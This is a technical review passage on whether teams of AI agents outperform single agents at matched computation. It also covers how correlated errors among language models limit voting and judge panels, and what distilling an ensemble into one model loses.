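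Tran and Kiela ran the experiment with four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts. In their main team design, a planner divides the question into steps, workers handle the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. They also tried debate and three other designs. Each system had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

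| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because the models barely reason with 100 tokens. The single agent leads in every other row, though debate comes within a point of it at the larger budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the plain single agent by three to five points at every budget of 500 tokens or more. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think longer reduced that lead to between zero and three points.

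The single agent and the team had the same token limits, but models often used less than the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. The single agent still scored higher, 33.1% against 28.7%. The team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The team's reasoning considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it to a wrong one.

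Tran and Kiela tested the exception for badly used contexts by corrupting the text given to one of the models, Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced at random, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't produce the same reversal. This is some evidence that a step-by-step team handles heavily corrupted text better, but few real contexts are that corrupted. The team's agents also all used the same model, so a developer could presumably get the same benefit by running one model in steps.

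### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the PACE rule to nine published studies that together tested 516 team configurations, including the studies by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Among the comparisons that could be checked both ways, teams beat a single quick pass in 123, but 53 of those wins disappeared against a baseline that drew several answers. Across all 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams were on average about 4 points less accurate than the single agent (a mean difference of −0.042), and they did not beat it in 74% of the comparisons.

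The audit shows only that published teams had no consistent advantage once the single model could use more computation. It doesn't measure the average harm done by teamwork, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and many of the teams were poor to begin with. On average, the teams in the collection scored 3.2 points below even a single quick pass. Most of the 53 lost wins had been small enough to be chance. In the only two studies that enforced a shared budget, teams trailed by 1.2 points.

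One study in the audit found an advantage for teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by estimated computing time, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. At about 20 times the computing time of a single answer, voting scored 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In a mixture-of-agents, several runs answer separately, later runs read all the answers and write improved ones, and a last run combines them. With 1,000 questions, debate's lead over voting could easily be chance, but the mixture's lead is less likely to be. However, in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, a mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the smaller model is worse at combining answers.

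A result from outside the audit agrees with most of the audit's findings. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a three-role team after tuning each automatically. The team's structure added 1.5 points, a difference well within chance. Even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

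### When agents hold different evidence

In all these tests, every agent could see the whole question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a counterpart to Tran and Kiela's argument that covers teams whose members see different things. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be what every agent sees and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that only agents $1, \dots, K$ see. If

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0,$$

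the private evidence adds nothing about the answer to what everybody already knows, and no conversation, however long, can add anything either. Communication can bring in information only when this quantity is above zero.

The condition has to consider all the private evidence together. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the bits, $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus X_3$, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. An agent can only guess the answer until it knows all three bits, because a missing bit is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged. A developer who checked the agents' evidence one piece at a time, or in pairs, would wrongly conclude that the agents had nothing useful to tell one another.

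Agents may not share the useful evidence they have. In a hidden-profile task, a design borrowed from psychology, the facts everyone sees favour a wrong option, while private facts spread among the agents favour the right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave 200 such problems, each with four candidates, to five copies of Llama3.1-8B. All five copies saw the same four criteria favouring a decoy, but each saw only two of the six criteria favouring the right candidate.

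| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated problems | 24.8% |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote of five runs with split evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 runs with split evidence | 1.0% |

Voting makes things worse here because most runs choose the decoy, so a larger vote selects it more reliably. Debate did beat voting with about the same number of tokens, but random guessing would score 25%, and irrelevant messages helped more than real ones did. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of the debates. A single run with all the evidence used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. These results come from one small model, and stronger ones may share evidence much better. But if a developer can pool the evidence, the obvious choice is to give it all to one agent.

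### Tests on current models

Most controlled comparisons use small or older models on short questions. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five subagents at once. The testers also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The score is the share of an application's interface tests that pass.

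| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application, alone → team | Median minutes, alone → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

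The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, mostly because every call resends the subagent's context to the model. Only the first gain, 7.3 points for Sol at medium effort, was statistically significant. That gain may also come from the extra spending. If Sol's score rose in a straight line with cost between its two single-agent settings, a single agent would score about 83.5% at the medium-effort team's cost, 1.4 points below the team. Vals AI ran each configuration only once and didn't try spending the team's budget on several separate attempts.

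Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found clearer gains from teams on a different task. Their agents had to recreate 200 programs from documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. The teams cost three to seven times as much as single agents. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on the work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% alone and 61.8% as a team. Instructions to plan, write and then verify raised the single agent to 57.7% and the team to 63.1%, cutting the team's lead from 9.7 points to 5.4.

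The workers contributed most before any coding began. Teams that used workers only to explore the original program and plan the work did as well as teams that used them throughout, and cost half as much. Each worker ran the program on different inputs and reported what it did. Those reports contained facts that weren't in the leader's context, so the data processing inequality doesn't rule out a gain from them.

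### What extra computation does not explain

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that communication can improve results more than further attempts do. Agents all running on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, had 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up graphics-chip code and writing computer-checked proofs, and software scored every submission. In a team of ten, each agent had its own context and posted notes to a shared forum. On eight of the 12 tasks, the average team beat the best of ten agents working alone. When the total was 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten tasks. On one task, formalizing a proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

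The budgets were equal in agents and hours, but not necessarily in tokens. Still, giving a lone agent more time barely helped on a machine-learning task, where its average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours scored 5.4 points higher than one, but Wang and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model, that taking the better of two agents working alone would gain about as much. The advantage of sharing notes appears in larger teams. It requires separate contexts, in which agents try different things and get different results from the scoring software, but not a second network.

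A team's advantage also depends on whether the task splits into independent parts. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that when researchers held token budgets constant, teams improved results by 81% on financial analysis that could be split this way. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what the next step can do, every team design did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

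Comparing teams and single agents at equal computation also hides speed, which is one reason people use teams. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, described in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, 100 agents were well ahead of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a few days. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and the rest to the strength of the model. Running many copies at once requires separate contexts and a lot of hardware, but the copies can all share one set of weights.

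Some benefits can't come from more computation in a single context. However long an agent reasons, it can't read a document it has no permission to open. Test scores like these also don't measure whether a reviewer would notice that a coder had been misled, so they can't settle the value of independent monitoring. And repeated runs of one model may keep making the same mistake, however many of them vote. Using different models might help, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's small trial, mixing Llama3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B improved the vote's score by only 0.3 points, even though it reduced the correlation between their errors by 0.175.

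## Do separate AI models make different mistakes?

A vote among several models can only correct a mistake that most of the voters don't share. Suppose three voters each answer 80% of questions correctly and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If three models are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always give the same answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement is no further evidence that the answer is correct.

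Real groups of models fall between these extremes. Error correlation, written $r$, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. If $n$ models each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$, the error of their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

Independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated group is therefore worth only

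$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth $3/2.54$, or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth $3/1.4$, or about 2.1. Adding models helps less and less, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
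| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Panels of AI judges, models that grade or label text, can be worth far fewer independent votes than they have members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. The last four judges added only 0.22 of a vote in total. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a mean correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models that searched for software containing cryptography were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

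The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. For example, suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.375 between each pair's errors. If all three share a single answer on 37.5% of questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 86% of the time. The same correlation can arise if exactly two voters err on 30% of questions, with each pair doing so equally often, and nobody errs on the rest. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, less often than any single voter.

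### Programs written by people who never conferred

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voting routine takes the majority output. Calculations of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities.

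The students each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on over 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

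About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and each common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that voting may still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently.

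In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models in five agent systems with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems.

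Voting in threes still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests, though Ron and colleagues consider the result strong evidence for the method. About 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, presumably because two of their members usually had the same bug and outvoted the third.

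### How often language models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

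Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Models with different brand names can make almost all the same mistakes on the questions they both miss. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

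They also had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated a market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of this overlap may be justified, since the models could be correctly identifying unsuitable applicants. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next may make the same mistake.

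Accurate models agree more partly because they are right more often, so a study of shared mistakes has to adjust for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for this called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 70%, then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$. Observed agreement of 0.76 would then give a CAPA of $0.24/0.48 = 0.5$.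 A CAPA of 0 would mean the models agree no more often than independent ones.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't prove that making a model more capable makes its errors more like other models' errors. The models tested are also a generation or more behind today's.

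Similarity also affected how models graded one another. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy across nine judges and still found that models more similar to the judge got higher scores. Excluding a judge's own answers from a contest therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

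### Three forecasters and fifteen lawyers

The correlation of 0.77 in the worked example comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had already resolved. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The mean rose from 0.77 to 0.78 when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

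By the formula above, averaging the three models would reduce the variance of their errors by only about 15%. It would reduce their shared bias even less, since all three overestimated the chance of a yes.

But the correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Each forecast's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by half in the same direction on each question. Ordinary uncertainty about the future therefore raises the correlation. It can't explain all of the models' error, because the Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084 and the models had 0.161 to 0.183. But the community could follow the news, while each model saw only the question's title and background. The models therefore had almost the same evidence, despite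 their separate weights and training.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models' majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the disappointing vote to correlated errors, but the models' unequal skill also matters. Their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every vote counted equally, so weaker models could outvote the best one. The vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, which scored 74.6%. Still, 15 independent voters with these accuracies would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate.

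At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of questions.

### Hard questions can look like shared flaws

Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law were about a document that the prompt didn't include, or a court ruling issued after the models' training. Nearly every model failed these questions, but failing for lack of information doesn't show that the models reason alike.

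Models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and has a 60% chance on each question in the hard half, where the models err independently. Each model scores 80% overall, but their errors across the whole test have a correlation of 0.25 because they all fall in the hard half. A majority vote of three models scores 82.4%, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent across the whole test. The correlation makes voting less useful, but replacing one of these models with a less closely related one wouldn't help.

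The published measures handle this problem differently, and their numbers are not interchangeable:

| Measure | What raises it | Result for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Choosing the same wrong option | 1/3 with four equally tempting options |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | Agreeing more than accuracy predicts | 0 if all questions are equally hard |
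| Correlation of signed errors (Spiro) | Missing in the same direction by similar amounts | Above 0 when outcomes are uncertain |

The 60% agreement on Helm, for example, can't go into the formula for effective voters. It leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong. It also rises if one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the Helm and HuggingFace data with a statistical model in which each answer option has its own difficulty. Most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the original study of correlated errors.

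The correction can also hide shared blind spots, because the statistical model estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects are treated as hard, and the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues began with OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. The excess correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers, for which different questions were difficult. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement.

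They leave open whether the models in Helm truly share flaws. In the HuggingFace data, models grouped by developer and family, and neither overall accuracy nor subject matter explained the grouping, so they conclude that some of the dependence there is real. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the trend with capability, but it doesn't settle how much of the overall agreement comes from difficulty.

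### Another run, another prompt or another model

A developer who wants different mistakes can run the same model again, change its prompt, or bring in another model. Running it again removes only the random part of its error. On question $i$, run $k$ of model $m$ has an error of

$$e_{mik} = b_{mi} + \varepsilon_{mik},$$

where $b_{mi}$ is the model's typical error on that question and $\varepsilon_{mik}$ is the scatter from run to run. More runs average out the scatter but leave the typical error untouched.

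*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures scatter and typical error separately in Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unfamiliar quantities. The scatter was almost perfectly independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the typical errors of different models had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme values. Switching models therefore changed the typical error less than one might hope. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

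*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the options, using computer code. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one asking for an unconventional solution. They then formed groups of three programs, took majority votes, and calculated how much of the improvement expected if programs failed independently each kind of group achieved, with a score of 1 meaning all of it.

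| What the three programs have in common | Score if they share it | Score if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, although even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible improvement. With five programs instead of three, the mixed groups stayed at 0.44 and the same-model groups fell to 0.24. The row for prompts doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, since programs with the same prompt could still come from different models. The row for models is better evidence, because programs from one model scored only 0.27 even though they could differ in both prompt and language.

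Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where the extra similarity between programs from the same model also roughly doubled. Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause, so test results alone can make programs look more diverse than they are.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tests the effect of prompts within one model on a mathematics competition by giving eight voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. No change of prompt moved the score by more than about two points, while replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one from the same series raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

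Separate weights don't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. The two judges had separate weights but learned from the same material for the same purpose. This comparison covers only one small set of judges, but it suggests that developers should look for differences in training as well as separate weights.

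### When a mixed team is worth the trouble

Using different models has a drawback if the extra models are worse. In the programming study, trios from one model were more reliable than mixed trios, at 92% against 90%, presumably because strong models contributed more of the programs. A developer has to choose models that are both good and different.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, propose a way to choose a team of models. It starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. They prove that if errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models, so correlation between errors is the only reason to choose any others.

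The researchers tested the procedure on medical exam questions that they had turned into true-or-false statements. The procedure began with GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 within a family. These are correlations in a hidden score from the researchers' statistical model, so they aren't directly comparable with the raw error correlations above.

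On the medical questions, the mixed team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The mixed team also did slightly better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where teams of six had error rates of 14.1% and 14.9% respectively. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9% on the medical questions, so adding the next four most accurate models did not help, while adding four well-chosen ones lowered the rate by about half a percentage point. A rule that penalised similarity too heavily produced a team with a higher error rate than either, about 17.3%, because it selected models that were right only two-thirds of the time.

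There is also a limit to what selection can achieve. If all the models have accuracy $\alpha$ and their hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, Turkmen and colleagues show that the error rate of even an unlimited team can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average correlation in the medical test was 0.55. For models that are right 80% of the time, this gives a floor of about 12.8%, even with the best possible rule for combining their answers.

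For each pattern of answers from a team's models, the software in these tests chose the verdict that had most often been correct on thousands of questions with known answers. Unlike a simple majority vote, this method can favor one model over several others when past results support it. But the number of patterns doubles with every added model. With all 12 models, many patterns were too rare to learn from, and performance got worse. A developer without a large set of checked answers would have to choose the team and weight its votes largely by guesswork.

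## What is lost when an ensemble is distilled into one model?

Because ensemble members share some errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but their disagreement is still a useful warning. However, an ensemble of ten networks has to run all ten for every question. Developers can avoid this extra computation by distilling the ensemble into a single student model.

In standard ensemble distillation, the student learns the members' average prediction. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the probability $p_m(y \mid x)$, training minimises

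$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y \mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_\phi(y \mid x)\Big),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the student's prediction and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in context distillation.

Distilling an ensemble into one model preserves much of the ensemble's accuracy. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained an ensemble of 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A single classifier had an error rate of 8.0%, the ensemble 6.2% and the distilled model 6.7%, so the distilled model kept about 70% of the ensemble's improvement.

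### Two ensembles with the same average

An ensemble's uncertainty has two parts. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the question itself, and knowledge uncertainty is the part that appears as disagreement among the members. With $H$ for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a prediction is, and $\bar p$ for the average prediction,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

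Suppose two ensembles answer a yes-or-no question. In one, every member gives "yes" a probability of 50%. In the other, half the members give it 99% and half give it 1%.

| | All say 50% | Half say 99%, half say 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Data uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

If every member of an ensemble predicts 50%, the question might be about a coin toss, where consulting more sources wouldn't help. If half the members are nearly certain of one answer and half are nearly certain of the opposite, half of them have probably learned something false, and a person could look the answer up. Averaging the predictions gives a training target of 50% in both cases. A student that learns this target perfectly gives the same output for both, so the user can no longer see when the members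 disagree. More training data or a larger student wouldn't help, because the target itself leaves out the disagreement.

### What the warning is worth

A language model's own uncertainty can't reveal an error that it makes confidently. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparing its answers with other models' answers can. They sampled answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different developers, and measured how much more a model's answers differed from the other models' answers than from one another. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, its wrong answers disagreed significantly more with the other models' answers than its right ones did. This difference was weaker when the model's own answers were inconsistent. Combining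 this measure with the model's own inconsistency detected errors better than using inconsistency alone, with ten answers in total for each method.

A second model can also warn that an answer may be wrong without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read another's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is no better than chance. On MMLU exam questions, this improbability scored 73% on average and the answering model's own entropy 59%.

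The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's own entropy scored 50%, no better than chance, while Qwen's surprise at OLMo's answers scored 90%. Qwen also did better on the exam, so part of its advantage may have come from being able to answer the questions itself, though across all pairs the gap in ability didn't predict how well the method worked. A second model doesn't always help. On trivia questions with supporting text, Llama-3-8B's surprise at its own answers scored 89%, while Qwen's surprise at those answers scored 77%.

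### Teaching a student to predict disagreement

Malinin and colleagues proposed a fix called ensemble distribution distillation. The student learns from each member's prediction separately and describes the spread of these predictions with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible predictions. For each answer $c$, the student outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$. Its predicted probability for $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these numbers over all answers. A large $\alpha_0$ means that the members' predictions cluster tightly around their average.

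In the yes-or-no example, the student could output $(50, 50)$ for the unanimous ensemble and $(0.04, 0.04)$ for the divided one. Both outputs give "yes" a probability of 50%, but the knowledge uncertainty is about 0.01 bits for the first and 0.91 bits for the second. A single network can therefore express the lost distinction, but whether it learns to do so correctly has to be tested.

Malinin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar photographs from images in LSUN, a dataset that none of the classifiers had trained on. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The columns for the single network and the standard student use total uncertainty, the only kind those models provide, and the other columns use knowledge uncertainty.

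| Training images | Single network | Ensemble | Standard student | Distribution student | Distribution student with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |

The standard student was more accurate than a single ordinary network but worse at this. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a student that learned the spread recovered most of the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble itself also did better there with knowledge uncertainty than with total uncertainty, which scored only 82.4. On CIFAR-10, the two measures worked equally well for the ensemble.

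The results in the last column required extra images from outside the original training set, labelled with the ensemble's predictions. An artificial example shows why. The researchers trained networks on points arranged in three spirals. The student correctly learned where the classes overlapped, but its estimate of knowledge uncertainty was too low in some regions far from the spirals. Adding a ring of distant points to its training data fixed this, but the developer had to know where to put the ring.

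*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the student one output section, or head, for each member of the ensemble. All the heads share a large body that processes the input, so the design lies between running the networks separately, with nothing shared, and merging them completely. A single head first learns the ensemble's average output. It is then copied, and each copy learns to imitate a different member.

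Hydra gives the distilled model a head for every ensemble member, but that doesn't guarantee that the heads will differ as the members did. With 50 members on CIFAR-10, Hydra was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the standard student and 92.3% for the ensemble. However, the average disagreement among its heads was 0.0074, about 93% lower than the ensemble's 0.1055. On rotated handwritten digits, Hydra's heads matched the ensemble's disagreement much more closely than a Dirichlet student did, with an average error of 0.053 compared with 0.294.

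Neither method suited tasks with very many possible answers. Hydra's extra heads became expensive, and the original Dirichlet training failed to converge. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, found that it put most of its effort into answers with tiny probabilities. Their remedy first summarises the members' predictions for each input as a single Dirichlet distribution, the proxy target, which the student then learns to match. The proxy keeps the ensemble's average and sets its concentration to

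$$\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\,\bar D},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\bar D$ is the average divergence between the ensemble's mean prediction and those of its members. More disagreement therefore gives a lower concentration. They also add 1 to each parameter to keep training stable.

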